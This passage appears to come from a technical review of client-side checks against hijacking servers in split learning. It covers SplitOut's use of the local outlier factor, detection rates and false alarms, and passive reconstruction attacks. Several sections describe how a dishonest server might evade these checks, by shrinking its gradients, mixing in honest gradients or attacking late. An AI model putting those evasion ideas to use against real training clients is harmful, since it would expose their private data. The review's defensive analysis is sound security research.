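The stand-in does not need the same weights as the server's layers. With 64 images per batch, 1% of the data gives the client 9 honest gradients on MNIST and 7 on the CIFAR datasets. Erdoğan and colleagues report that each CIFAR gradient has 1,728 entries, which matches the number of weights in a first layer with 64 filters of 3 × 3 pixels and three colour channels. On CIFAR, the client therefore compares each new gradient with only seven others in a space of 1,728 dimensions.

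### The local outlier factor

Step 3 uses the local outlier factor (LOF), which Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues (2000) designed to find rare cases in large datasets, such as criminal activity in online trade. LOF compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours. The user chooses the number of neighbours, $k$.

The $k$-distance of a point $o$ is the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. The reachability distance from $p$ to $o$ is the ordinary distance $d(p,o)$, unless $p$ is so close to $o$ that the $k$-distance of $o$ is larger:

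$$r_k(p,o) = \max\{k\text{-distance}(o),\; d(p,o)\}$$

The local density of $p$ is 1 divided by its average reachability distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours. The LOF score is the average density of those neighbours divided by the density of $p$. A score near 1 means that $p$ is in about as dense an area as its neighbours, and a much higher score means that $p$ is isolated.

Suppose that gradients are single numbers, that the client has stored honest gradients at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and that $k = 2$. The two outer points have a $k$-distance of 2 and the two inner points a $k$-distance of 1. Each of the four has an average reachability distance of 1.5 to its two nearest neighbours, so they all have the same density, 1/1.5. The score of a new gradient is then its own average reachability distance divided by 1.5:

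| New gradient | Nearest honest gradients | Reachability distances | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 3 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 3 and 2 | 3 and 4 | 3.5 | 2.33 |

The gradient at 1.5 is normal and the one at 6 is an outlier. Whether the one at 4 is an outlier depends on the threshold. Erdoğan and colleagues write that a score above 1 generally indicates an outlier, but they used a software library whose default threshold is 1.5, according to scikit-learn's *sklearn.neighbors.LocalOutlierFactor*. They probably kept the default, because ordinary points score around 1 and a threshold of 1 would flag many of them.

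The *SplitOut* paper also misprints the formula for the reachability distance, using the $k$-distance of $p$ instead of that of $o$. None of the $k$ nearest neighbours of $p$ can be farther away than the $k$-distance of $p$, so the maximum always equals that distance and the reachability distance has no effect. With this formula, the honest gradients at 0 and 3 in the example would score 2 and count as outliers. This fits Schubert's remark in *Class SimplifiedLOF&lt;O&gt;* that a version of LOF without reachability distances gives less stable results on normal points.

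The misprint probably did not affect the experiments, because the library code by Goix and Gramfort follows the original definition, at least in an earlier release than the one Erdoğan and colleagues used. New code written from the paper should also use the original definition.

### A local method with a global setting

Erdoğan and colleagues set $k$ to one less than the number of honest gradients, the highest possible value, because this consistently worked best on their datasets. With this setting, nearly all honest gradients count as neighbours, so the method is no longer very local.

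With this setting, the $k$-distance of an honest gradient is the distance to the farthest of the others. No honest gradient can be farther from it than that, so all honest gradients end up with nearly the same density. Let $R$ be the average of these farthest distances. If a new gradient lies outside the honest group, farther from each member than the other members are, its score is roughly

$$\text{score} \approx \frac{\text{average distance to the honest gradients}}{R}$$

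A new gradient inside the group scores about 1. In effect, the client measures how far a gradient lies from the honest group as a whole, relative to the group's width. This makes the check more lenient in the example, where raising $k$ from 2 to 3 lowers the score of the gradient at 6 from 2.33 to 1.57.

Breunig and colleagues advise using at least 10 neighbours, because with fewer, chance fluctuations can give high scores even to evenly spread points. A SplitOut client that uses 1% of its data has 8 neighbours on MNIST and 6 on CIFAR. Its estimate of $R$ depends on how far apart those few gradients happen to be.

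### Results with a known architecture

Erdoğan and colleagues ran the first epoch 100 times for each attack and dataset, with 1% of the data for the local run and a window of ten verdicts. The client flagged every run of FSHA and of the alignment-based backdoor attack. Detection took about 1.1% of the epoch on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 1.3% on the CIFAR datasets, which in each case is about batch 10, the first at which the client can decide. In the 2023 version of the paper, the server's FSHA reconstructions at that point had a structural similarity to the originals below 0.001.

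The false positive rate was 0 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.14 on CIFAR-100. (The earlier version gives 0.02 for CIFAR-100 as well.) SplitGuard's Voting rule had a similar rate of 0.11 on CIFAR-100 but took about fifty times as long to detect the attack.

The client needs the vote over ten gradients when the data are varied photographs. When it acted on single verdicts, it flagged 98% of honest runs on both CIFAR datasets, because one unusual gradient among 782 was enough to raise an alarm. On MNIST, the client raised no false alarms with single verdicts and detected FSHA after 1.2 batches on average. At least on MNIST, hijacked gradients differ from honest ones from the start, before either kind of server has learned much.

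The choice of algorithm matters too. Erdoğan and colleagues also tried a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the honest examples. On CIFAR-10, it flagged every honest run until the client used 75% of its data, even after a search for good settings. LOF needed only 1% of the data and one setting, the number of neighbours.

They also tested FSHA on EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten digits. With as little as 0.1% of its data, or three batches, the client flagged all attacked runs and no honest ones. However, the detection time they print for this dataset is wrong, because it corresponds to 0.15 of a batch and the client waits for ten. They seem to have divided ten batches by the dataset's 240,000 images instead of its 3,750 batches.

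### When the client has the wrong architecture

A client may know only roughly what network the server runs. To test this case, Erdoğan and colleagues had the client simulate a network of four ResNet blocks with 1.8 million weights, while the actual network had six blocks and 3.3 million weights. In the results they highlight, the local run used 75% of the client's data. The client flagged every FSHA run on all four datasets, with false positive rates of 0 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 0.04 on CIFAR-10 and 0.06 on CIFAR-100.

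With less data, the mismatch did no harm on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but made the check useless on the other two datasets. The table compares the false positive rates for a window of ten, from 100 runs with the correct architecture and 50 with the wrong one:

| Share of data in local run | CIFAR-10, correct | CIFAR-10, wrong | CIFAR-100, correct | CIFAR-100, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 1 | 0.14 | 1 |
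| 10% | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 25% | 0 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

A client that simulated the smaller network on 1% of its data flagged every server, honest or tampering. SplitOut's low overhead on varied photographs therefore depends on the client knowing the server's architecture. The test covers only the case where the client's network is smaller than the server's, so it does not show how close an approximation has to be.

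More data did not always help, even with the correct architecture. On CIFAR-100, the false positive rate rose from 0.14 to 0.41 when the client went from 1% to 10% of its data, and only reached 0 at 50%. Erdoğan and colleagues do not explain the rise. The later fall is easier to understand, since a longer local run covers more stages of training and so widens the honest group, though this also makes attacks harder to spot. With all the data, detection on CIFAR-100 took 8% of the epoch, or about 63 batches, and the client missed one FSHA run in 100 on CIFAR-10. Half the data looks like the better choice on CIFAR-100, because it gave no false alarms and detection took only about 11 batches.

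### Why distances still work in 1,728 dimensions

Distance-based methods often work poorly on high-dimensional data. Under fairly general conditions, the distances between random points become more alike as dimensions are added, until the nearest point is hardly closer than the farthest. Erdoğan and colleagues therefore asked why LOF worked so well on gradients.

Erdoğan and colleagues measured the average distances among honest and hijacked gradients from the first epoch on CIFAR-10, for both FSHA and the backdoor attack. Honest gradients were close to each other. Hijacked gradients were farther from the honest ones, and farther still from one another. Two-dimensional maps also showed a tight cluster of honest gradients inside a wide cloud of hijacked ones. The researchers found similar patterns on Fashion-MNIST and EMNIST. The direct measurements are better evidence than the maps, which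 distort distances.

Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012) explain in *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data* that having many dimensions can even make outliers easier to detect. As dimensions are added, distances between points from the same distribution become more alike, but a point that deviates in every dimension stands out more. One of their examples is a cloud of normally distributed points with an outlier two standard deviations from the centre in each dimension. In one dimension, this outlier is unremarkable because about one ordinary point in twenty is at least as far out. In 1,728 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1, two ordinary points are about 59 apart, give or take 1, while the outlier is about 93 from a typical point. Dimensions in which the outlier looks normal weaken the effect.

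The distances that Erdoğan and colleagues measured may arise simply because hijacked gradients are longer than honest ones. Two perpendicular gradients of lengths $a$ and $b$ are $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$ apart. If all the gradients are perpendicular to each other, and honest ones have length 1 and hijacked ones length 3, then two honest gradients are 1.4 apart, an honest and a hijacked one are 3.2 apart, and two hijacked ones are 4.2 apart. These distances rank in the same order as the measured ones.

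If so, a server might evade the check by shrinking its gradients. In the example, hijacked gradients of length 3 score about 2.2, but the score drops to 1 if the server shrinks them to length 1. The client would flag only gradients more than about 1.9 times as long as honest ones. Shrinking the gradients would normally slow the attack, but Erdoğan and colleagues trained with Adam, an update rule that largely cancels their overall scale. Real gradients are not all perpendicular, and nobody appears to have tried this evasion, so it may not work. A client could guard against it by also comparing the gradients' directions, as Gradients Scrutinizer does.

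### Does such a client still need the server?

SplitOut requires the client to run the whole network, a task split learning was supposed to spare it. Erdoğan and colleagues acknowledge this tension, but argue that many clients, such as hospitals and universities, use split learning mainly to train on combined data, and that running nine batches is a small burden.

This is a good answer for a client that is short of time but not memory. In the comparison by Vepakomma and colleagues, training the whole network took about 190 times as much computation per client as split learning. If that ratio holds for each batch, a local run on 1% of the data takes as much computation as about two ordinary epochs of the client's own layers, which is manageable over a long training run. A run on 75% of the data would take as much as about 140 epochs, which few clients would accept if they chose split learning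 to save computation.

A client cannot use the method if it lacks the memory to train the model on even one batch, as when a phone cannot hold a language model for training. The check therefore excludes many of the clients that depend most on the server's hardware, as well as clients whose server keeps the architecture secret.

A hospital that can train the whole network could use federated learning to benefit from other hospitals' data. In federated learning, each client computes its own gradients and the server only combines the clients' updates, so the server cannot simply substitute a different loss, although private data can leak in other ways. SplitOut is most useful to clients that have enough memory to run the whole network for a few batches but not enough computing power to train it for many epochs.

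## What a passed check does not rule out

If a client runs one of the three checks for a whole epoch and gets no alarm, how much it can conclude depends on whether the check is complete and sound. A check is complete if an honest server passes it, and sound if a dishonest server fails it. Both terms come from the theory of proof systems, where one party tries to convince another that it did a computation correctly.

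Completeness and soundness are both matters of degree. Completeness is 1 minus the false positive rate. SplitOut flagged 14 of 100 honest runs on CIFAR-100 with its smallest local run, so its completeness there was 0.86. Soundness against a particular attack is the true positive rate for that attack.

Soundness is much harder to measure than completeness. For a given task and network, there is only one honest way to compute a gradient, so a client can estimate completeness by repeating honest runs. There are endless dishonest ways, and a true positive rate of 1 against FSHA covers one of them. A cryptographic proof of soundness covers every strategy open to a cheater with limited computing power. Nobody has proved anything like that for these checks. Each is sound only for a class of servers:

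- SplitGuard catches servers whose gradients react little to wrong labels.
- Gradients Scrutinizer catches servers whose gradients are hardly more similar within classes than between them, or develop unsteadily.
- SplitOut catches servers whose gradients lie far from those of an honest local run.

Plain FSHA belongs to all three classes, which is why all three checks catch it.

### Servers that also train the agreed task

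A server can return a mixture of the gradients from the agreed task and from its attack. Premise 2 of the argument for label-dependence checks, that the attacker's loss ignores the labels, is then false. The client has to rely on premise 5, that a server cannot imitate honest label dependence without giving up the attack.

In *SplitGuard*, Erdoğan and colleagues tested a server that returned the average of the FSHA loss and the classification loss. Every decision rule flagged all 100 runs on each of the four datasets. The same group repeated the test for *SplitOut*, which flagged every run on MNIST and CIFAR-100 and 98% of runs on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

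Multiplying the published detection times by the number of batches in an epoch shows how the mixture affected each check:

| Average batch at detection | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SplitOut, plain FSHA | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| SplitOut, averaged losses | 11 | 27 | 20 | 50 |
| SplitGuard (Voting), plain FSHA | 516 | 516 | 547 | 508 |
| SplitGuard (Voting), averaged losses | 300 | 291 | 368 | 313 |

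SplitOut took up to five times as long to flag the mixture, as expected, since its gradients are partly honest. SplitGuard's Voting rule flagged the mixture faster than plain FSHA, which makes little sense because the mixture's scores were higher and closer to an honest server's. The two experiments probably used different settings. If so, the published false positive rates may not apply to the second one, and a perfect true positive rate is less informative without them.

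The scores under the averaged losses also tended to rise during the epoch as the network learned to classify. So a server that trains the agreed task alongside its own task may become harder to tell from an honest one in later epochs.

Mixed objectives are also a concern in the private-label setup, although Erdoğan and colleagues suggest they are a concern only in the label-sharing setup, where the server has the labels. An honest server in the private-label setup computes label-dependent gradients without seeing the labels, so a dishonest one can do the same.

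Fu and colleagues showed that a tampering server that trains the agreed task can pass SplitGuard by recognising the altered-label batches. Both passive checks caught that server, Gradients Scrutinizer on CIFAR-10 and SplitOut in every run on all four of its datasets.

A client that runs two checks and stops if either raises an alarm can catch more tampering, but it will also stop more honest runs. On CIFAR-100, Voting raises false alarms on 11% of honest runs and SplitOut on 14%, so together they would flag between 14% and 25%, depending on how often their false alarms coincide.

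Fu and colleagues tested Gradients Scrutinizer against four label-aware variants of FSHA, including one that gave the honest gradient 80% of the weight. The check flagged all four on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA and ImageNet. At detection, the structural similarity between the server's reconstructions and the private images was at most 0.115.

### What honest gradients cost the attacker

These results would be more reassuring if label dependence always weakened the attack, since a server would then have to choose between passing the check and stealing the data. Fu and colleagues also let each variant run without interruption. The table compares the final structural similarity with that of the corresponding attack without labels:

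| Dataset | No label dependence | 80% honest gradient | Other three variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.792 | 0.830 | 0.504 to 0.831 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.699 | 0.434 | 0.433 to 0.681 |
| CelebA | 0.678 | 0.378 | 0.367 to 0.672 |
| ImageNet | 0.545 | 0.204 | 0.154 to 0.288 |

On ImageNet, every variant lost almost half of its similarity or more. But on CIFAR-10 and CelebA the best variant lost almost none, and on MNIST two variants did slightly better than the attack without labels. The scores accompany small selections of pictures, so small differences mean little. An attacker can apparently make its gradients depend on labels without losing much similarity, at least on some datasets. The client was protected in these tests because the imitation was poor enough for the check to recognise.

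When a server simply mixes two gradients, there is good reason to expect a trade-off in which giving the honest gradient more weight makes the update less useful for the attack. The evidence covers only a few attack weights. In *SplitGuard*, Erdoğan and colleagues compared reconstructions at weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.01. The pictures looked random at 0.01, while the difference between 1 and 0.5 was less clear. They judged this by eye, using pictures from servers that the check had stopped, and could not say whether the pattern would hold for other data and networks. Fu and colleagues report results for an attack weight of 0.2.

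Attack weights between 0.01 and 0.2 remain unexplored, and this range matters most. At a weight of 0, the server sends the same gradient as an honest server, so a server with a small enough weight must pass the check about as often as an honest one. Nobody has shown whether an attack with such a small weight would still recover anything useful.

The weights are also a poor measure of how honest a gradient is, because they ignore the lengths of the two parts. If the classifier has learned well and its gradient has length 0.1, while the attack's gradient has length 1, an 80/20 mixture contains an honest part of length 0.08 and a hostile part of length 0.2, so the hostile part is larger even though the gradient is nominally 80% honest. Fu and colleagues saw this shift toward the attack on MNIST and CelebA, which makes their result weaker evidence about a gradient that stays 80% honest throughout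 training.

### Servers that return exactly the honest gradient

Fu and colleagues note that if the server puts 100% of the weight on the honest gradient, it trains the agreed model and there is no hijacking to detect. The server still receives the client's intermediate outputs, though.

A server can return exactly the honest gradient at every step while keeping a copy of everything, including the intermediate outputs, any labels it receives, and its own weights at each step. The client gets the same numbers from this server as from an honest one. Any check that uses only those numbers must therefore give the same result for both, so its true positive rate against the copying server equals its false positive rate. SplitOut would flag this server in 14% of runs on CIFAR-100 and never on MNIST. A stricter threshold would flag it more often, but would flag honest servers equally often. Altering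 the labels does not help either, because the copying server processes them as an honest server would.

The check correctly passes this server, which has followed the protocol, but an untampered gradient does not show that the data are safe.

*Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (Zhu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tests how much the server can recover from its copies by comparing three attacks. UnSplit, an earlier attack by Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, searches for images and client weights that would together produce the observed outputs. The server needs no images similar to the client's, but it must know the architecture of the client's layers. PCAT, by Gao and Zhang, and SDAR, by Zhu and colleagues, require similar, labelled images. In both, the server trains its own imitation of the client's layers and a decoder that turns the imitation's outputs back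 into images. SDAR adds discriminators, which push the imitation's outputs to resemble the client's and the decoded images to resemble real ones.

FSHA's discriminator changes the client's layers to suit the server's decoder. SDAR instead adapts the server's networks to the client's layers, so none of this training affects the gradient the server returns.

Zhu and colleagues tested the attacks on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, a network of 20 layers. The table gives the mean squared error of the reconstructions, with pixel values between 0 and 1:

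| Attack | 9 layers on the client | 15 layers on the client |
|---|---|---|
| UnSplit | 0.0667 | 0.0663 |
| PCAT | 0.0237 | 0.0568 |
| SDAR | 0.0084 | 0.0212 |

A plain grey picture would have an error of about 0.064 on this dataset, so UnSplit recovered essentially nothing. SDAR's error was 0.0212, a typical deviation of about 15% of the pixel range, and the pictures it recovered were clearly recognisable. UnSplit also took almost two hours per batch at the deeper cut, while a training step with SDAR took 0.17 seconds. UnSplit does better on easier targets. When Cihangiroglu and colleagues ran it on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with a shallow cut, it recovered recognisable outlines of digits and clothes.

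Zhu and colleagues also ran FSHA with the deeper cut. They call SDAR's performance comparable and describe its pictures as "only slightly worse" than FSHA's. They plot FSHA's error over time but don't give a final value, so the exact gap is hard to state.

Two groups' measurements support the result. Cihangiroglu and colleagues ran SDAR in the private-label setup with the shallower cut and obtained an error of 0.0076, compared with the 0.0085 that Zhu and colleagues had reported.

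In *SplitGuard*, Erdoğan and colleagues strongly recommend keeping the labels private because this makes altered labels harder to recognise, but it offers the client little protection against a passive server like SDAR's. With the deeper cut, SDAR's error in the private-label setup was 0.0247, and the server also inferred 98.7% of the CIFAR-10 labels. It inferred about 74% on CIFAR-100 and 37% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

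Unlike FSHA, SDAR needs a labelled collection, and the images must come from the client's own classes. But the collection can be small. When it was 5% of the size of the client's data, the error rose from 0.0212 to 0.0297. Removing 10 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 from the collection raised the error from 0.0220 to 0.0329. The server also does not need to know the client's architecture. When it imitated the client with a different kind of network, the error on CIFAR-10 rose only to 0.0258.

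Zhu and colleagues argue that honest training even helps this attack, because the server's layers learn about the private data as they learn the agreed task, and an imitation trained to work with those layers benefits from that information. The trade-off between honest gradients and stolen data therefore applies only to hijacking. A server that moves from plain FSHA towards honest training may at first get worse reconstructed images, but once it trains honestly it can switch to a passive attack and get good ones again.

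A passive server also has plenty of time to attack. SplitOut can flag a plain hijacking attack at the tenth batch, while Zhu and colleagues ran SDAR for 20,000 batches, and its reconstructions kept improving. They point out that the server can repeat the attack on its stored copies with other settings. It could also use better attacks published after training ends.

Passive attacks violate premise 3, that the difference between the two losses reaches the returned gradient, because the attacker's losses stay on the server and the client receives only the gradient of the agreed loss. They also violate premise 5, because the server can compute an honest gradient and does not have to imitate one.

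An attacker with suitable labelled images now has little reason to hijack training. Hijacking yields slightly better reconstructions, but it ruins the agreed model and may raise an alarm. It remains attractive to a server that has only unlabelled images or wants to plant a backdoor in the client's layers. A label-dependence check makes these attacks riskier, but the client needs another kind of defence for its intermediate outputs. Cihangiroglu and colleagues protect these outputs against passive servers with their *LightSplit* method, and leave the detection of active servers to the client.

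### Attacks that begin after honest training

A server may also behave honestly at first and start hijacking the training later. Until then, it sends what an honest server would send, so no check can tell the two apart. A pass therefore covers only the steps the client has tested.

A server can delay its attack without losing much data, because the client normally sends every image again in each epoch. A server that starts hijacking in the tenth epoch can still reach the whole dataset if training continues long enough. It is less clear whether the attack works as well at that stage. *SplitOut* (Erdoğan et al.) notes that it is not trivial to apply attacks designed for untrained client layers to layers that have already learned something.

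Erdoğan and colleagues regard late attacks as a problem for all three checks, though the reasons seem to differ. SplitOut compares the server with a local run of one epoch, and they expect that it may treat honest gradients from later epochs as outliers. The client might then accuse an honest server if it keeps checking, but would miss a late attack if it stops. It could make new local runs at intervals, but these would take more computation.

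SplitGuard accumulates gradients over the whole run. If the client has sent 90 altered-label batches before the attack and 10 since, nine-tenths of the gradients in that group predate the attack, and the score may stay high for some time. The client could limit the calculation to recent batches, but the score would be noisier.

Gradients Scrutinizer is probably the best at detecting a server that starts tampering after behaving honestly. It computes the gap and the overlap from the current batch alone, so both should change as soon as the server switches. But a well-trained classifier's gradients are small and less clearly separated by label, so an honest server might also fail to reach the fixed threshold.

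Premise 4, that the client can see the difference before the attack succeeds, does not hold for late attacks. The experiments support it for attacks that start at the first step and clients that look for them during the first epoch.

Chronic Poisoning, the backdoor attack by Yu and colleagues, would be a good test of the three checks because it starts late and has a mixed objective. None of the papers that introduced the checks tested them against it, and more recent work has not done so either. The 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues bases its description of the checks on the original papers, and Cihangiroglu and colleagues rely on client-side detection against active servers without testing it themselves.

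## Deciding in time: false alarms, many clients and different tasks

A check is useful only if the client reaches a verdict before the server can read its data, and if that verdict is usually right. The table compares the three checks on image classification, against an FSHA server that attacks from the first step:

| | SplitGuard (Voting rule) | Gradients Scrutinizer | SplitOut (1% local run) |
|---|---|---|---|
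| What the client must know | Its labels; the architecture helps with tuning | Its labels | Its labels and the server's architecture |
| Extra work for the client | About 22% more time per epoch, plus discarded updates | Comparing all pairs of gradients in each batch | Training the whole network on 7 to 9 batches |
| Can the server notice? | Yes, if it recognises the altered labels | No | No |
| Batches until a verdict | 508 to 547 | 59 | 10 |
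| False positives, MNIST | 0 | Not reported | 0 |
| False positives, CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | Not reported | 0.02 |
| False positives, CIFAR-100 | 0.11 | Not tested | 0.14 |

Some clients cannot run any of these checks. In *SplitGuard*, Erdoğan and colleagues describe an app developer who operates the server and writes the software on the users' phones. A dishonest developer would leave the check out. The phone's operating system would have to enforce the check, for example by allowing only machine learning libraries that have one built in.

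### Detection speed and attack speed

Pasquini and colleagues divide FSHA into a setup phase, in which the server steers the client's layers towards its own encoder, and an inference phase, in which it decodes whatever the client sends. The client has to stop during setup, which takes about 1,000 steps on MNIST. It decides after 1% of that time with SplitOut, 6% with Gradients Scrutinizer, and 52% with SplitGuard's Voting rule. These percentages are rough because the attack and detection times come from experiments with different networks and learning rates.

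By batch 516, the server has learned something, but it is hard to say how much. Erdoğan and colleagues show the server's reconstructions at the moment of detection and judge them by eye. Under the Fast rule, the reconstructions are little more than noise. Under Voting, they lack the distinguishing features of the originals, especially on the CIFAR datasets. The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST reconstructions are more accurate than the CIFAR ones after the same number of batches.

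Voting is therefore riskiest on the easy datasets, where it is also unnecessary. On MNIST, the Avg-10 rule raised no false alarms in 100 honest runs and detected the attack after about 131 batches. A client can also speed up Voting by altering more batches. Altering three in ten instead of one in ten would cut the wait from about 500 batches to about 170, but an honest server would then train on three times as many wrong labels.

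A client that stops training cannot take back what it has already sent. After 516 batches of 64, the server holds the intermediate outputs of about 33,000 images, more than half of MNIST. With Gradients Scrutinizer it holds the outputs of 3,776 images, and with SplitOut 640. The server can still attack these stored outputs offline, and the partly hijacked layers that produced them may make this easier. Nobody appears to have measured how much it would recover.

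Differential privacy slows the attack, which would give a slow check more time. The client adds the noise after receiving the gradients, so it can still run the check on the originals. But the noise also harms honest training, so a faster check is a much better way to gain time. In tests by Fu and colleagues, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 83.4% to 74.9% with $\varepsilon = 10$, and to 66.0% with $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

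An attack that starts late is harder to time. The main text of *SplitOut* leaves such attacks to future work, but in an appendix Erdoğan and colleagues report 50 runs in which FSHA began in the second epoch. They varied how much data the client used for its local run of one epoch:

| Share of data in local run | Attacks flagged | Honest runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 100% | 68% |
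| 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 75% | 88% | 0% |
| 100% | 78% | 0% |

Only the run on half the data worked well, and a client would not know in advance what share of the data to use. Reference gradients from the second epoch of a local run worked better with little data. With 1% of the data, the client caught 96% of the attacks with no false alarms.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose that 1% of servers attack, that a check catches every attack and that it has a false positive rate of 2%. Among 10,000 servers, the check flags all 100 attackers and 198 of the 9,900 honest ones. An alarm is then right only 100 times out of 298, or about a third of the time. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of servers that attack, $T$ the true positive rate and $F$ the false positive rate,

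$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}$$

With the published false positive rates and $T = 1$, this gives:

| Check and dataset | False positive rate | Alarms that are right if 1% attack | If 10% attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitOut or Voting, CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 34% | 85% |
| Voting, CIFAR-100 | 0.11 | 8% | 50% |
| SplitOut, CIFAR-100 | 0.14 | 7% | 44% |
| Fast, CIFAR-100 | 0.90 | 1% | 11% |

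An alarm that is probably false can still be a good reason to stop. If losing the data would be ten times as bad as abandoning an honest server, stopping is the better choice whenever the probability of an attack exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. If 1% of servers attack, a client should by that standard stop after an alarm on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100. In either case, it should be slow to accuse the server.

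The rates are uncertain because each comes from 100 honest runs. A published rate of 0 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no errors in 100 runs is $0.97^{100}$, or about 5%. For results based on 50 runs, such as SplitOut's with the wrong architecture, the limit is about 6%. Two errors in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate of anything from 0.2% to 7%, so the "third of the time" in the first example could be anything from 13% to 81%.

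If 1% of servers attack, a client that wants nine out of ten alarms to be right needs a false positive rate of about 0.1%. Establishing such a rate would take almost 2,700 honest runs without a false alarm, and none of the published experiments comes close to that number.

Requiring a second check to confirm an alarm would help a great deal if the two checks made independent errors. Two checks with a 2% false-alarm rate each would both flag an honest server in 0.04% of runs, and 96% of the confirmed alarms would be right. The errors probably coincide more often than that, since SplitGuard and SplitOut both do worst on CIFAR-100. Confirmation also takes time, and a client has enough of it after a SplitOut alarm at batch 10 but hardly after a Voting alarm at batch 516.

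### Many clients

In Fu and colleagues' design, a client that detects hijacking stops training and immediately informs the others. With many clients, this makes false alarms a serious problem. If 50 clients test an honest server independently, each with a false positive rate of 2%, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or 64%. With 100 clients it is 87%.

The clients could agree to stop only if at least five of the 50 raise an alarm. If we again assume independent errors, that many alarms would occur in just 0.3% of honest runs. But if the task is hard, or all clients simulate the same wrong architecture, most of them may flag an honest server together. A dishonest server could also exploit the rule by attacking only four clients.

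Taking turns delays detection in the original protocol, where all clients train the same layers. The attack advances with every client's batch, but each client sees only its own gradients. If 50 clients take turns, one batch at a time, each has seen only 20 gradients when the attack on MNIST has had its 1,000 steps. That is enough for SplitOut's window of ten, but a client that waits for 59 gradients of its own would decide after almost 3,000 steps, and one that waits for 516 after more than 25,000. Many clients may be equivalent to one large client for training, but they are equivalent for detection only if they share what they see.

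Erdoğan and colleagues suggest that SplitGuard clients who trust each other combine their gradients and decide together. SplitGuard needs only the sum of the gradients in each set and their average length, so clients could pass these on with the layers without revealing individual gradients. For Gradients Scrutinizer, each client could pass on the average similarities from its own steps so that the next client can continue the curve. By sharing evidence this way, the clients would reach a verdict after about as many batches in total as a single client would need. However, a dishonest client could falsify the evidence to protect the server or raise a false alarm.

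Erdoğan and colleagues also suggest that clients who trust each other let just one of them run SplitGuard, to limit the harm from wrong labels. This seems unwise if the server can identify that client, because the server could then treat that client honestly and attack the others.

Fu and colleagues tested Gradients Scrutinizer on CIFAR-10 with three variants of split learning in which clients train in parallel. In Splitfed, with 100 clients, they averaged the layers of ten randomly chosen clients after every ten steps and sent the result to all clients. In the other two variants, 200 clients contacted the server in random order and kept their own layers, and one of these variants allows clients to use different architectures. The method separated honest from hijacked training about as well as it did with the original protocol.

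The results do not show how many of the steps each client took. If 200 clients share the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 equally, each has about four batches and would need 15 passes through its data to collect 59 gradients of its own. Clients that keep their own layers have a partial advantage, because the server has to hijack each set of layers separately.

### Batch size, uneven data and the cut layer

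Gradients Scrutinizer compares examples within a batch, so it has fewer pairs to compare when batches are small. With ten equally common classes, a batch of 64 contains about 202 pairs with the same label, a batch of 32 about 50, and a batch of 16 about 12. When Fu and colleagues reduced the batch size on CIFAR-10, they saw no obvious difference at 32. At 16, the similarities fluctuated more and the scores separated less clearly, but the client could still detect FSHA.

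They also made the class distributions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 uneven by drawing each class's share from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 1, which makes every division of the data among the classes equally likely. With ten classes, the most common has 29% of the examples on average, and the rarest has 1%. Same-label and different-label similarities moved closer together on both datasets, but the detection score got worse only on MNIST, and the client still caught the attack.

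Real clients can have far more uneven data. A clinic that treats a single disease may have only one label, so it has no different-label pairs and cannot compute the gap. SplitGuard would still work there, since the client can replace the label with any other class of the shared task.

Fu and colleagues tried four cuts, which left one to four residual blocks (groups of layers with a shortcut around them) on the client's side, and the check worked at each. SplitGuard and SplitOut have no comparable tests of batch size, uneven data or parallel training. SplitOut may be sensitive to uneven data because its reference gradients come from a few batches. If those batches lack a rare class, an honest gradient from a batch that contains it may look like an outlier.

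### Regression and training without labels

Erdoğan and colleagues argue that SplitGuard should work for any kind of data and any neural network, since the client can always change the labels. They tested only image classification, because FSHA was limited to images.

In regression, the network predicts a number, such as a patient's blood pressure. The usual loss is $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(r-y)^2$, where $r$ is the prediction and $y$ the correct value, so an honest server returns

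$$g = (r - y)\,\nabla_z r$$

This gradient depends on the label, but two examples with the same label need not have similar gradients. If two patients both have a blood pressure of 140 and the network predicts 130 and 150, the errors have opposite signs and push the predictions in opposite directions. Patients with different labels can also have the same error, for example if their true values are 120 and 160 and both predictions are 10 too low. Gradients Scrutinizer would therefore have to sort pairs by the sign of the error instead of by label. The client could do this in the private-label setup, where it knows the predictions. In the label-sharing setup, it could at best sort by whether the label is above or below average, which works while the network still predicts roughly the average for everyone.

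Altering labels carries over to regression more easily. If the client shuffles the labels within a batch, the typical error of a well-fitted network grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{(1+R^2)/(1-R^2)}$, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the labels that the predictions explain. The errors become 4.4 times as large at $R^2 = 0.9$, but only 1.1 times as large at $R^2 = 0.1$. As in classification, the signal is weak until the network has learned the task.

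Some networks learn without labels, for example by producing similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image. The agreed loss then ignores labels, as the attacker's does, so the main argument for the checks no longer applies. A client could perhaps send mismatched images as if they were versions of the same one and see whether the gradients change. SplitOut needs no such change, because the client can train locally on any agreed loss. None of these adaptations seems to have been tried.

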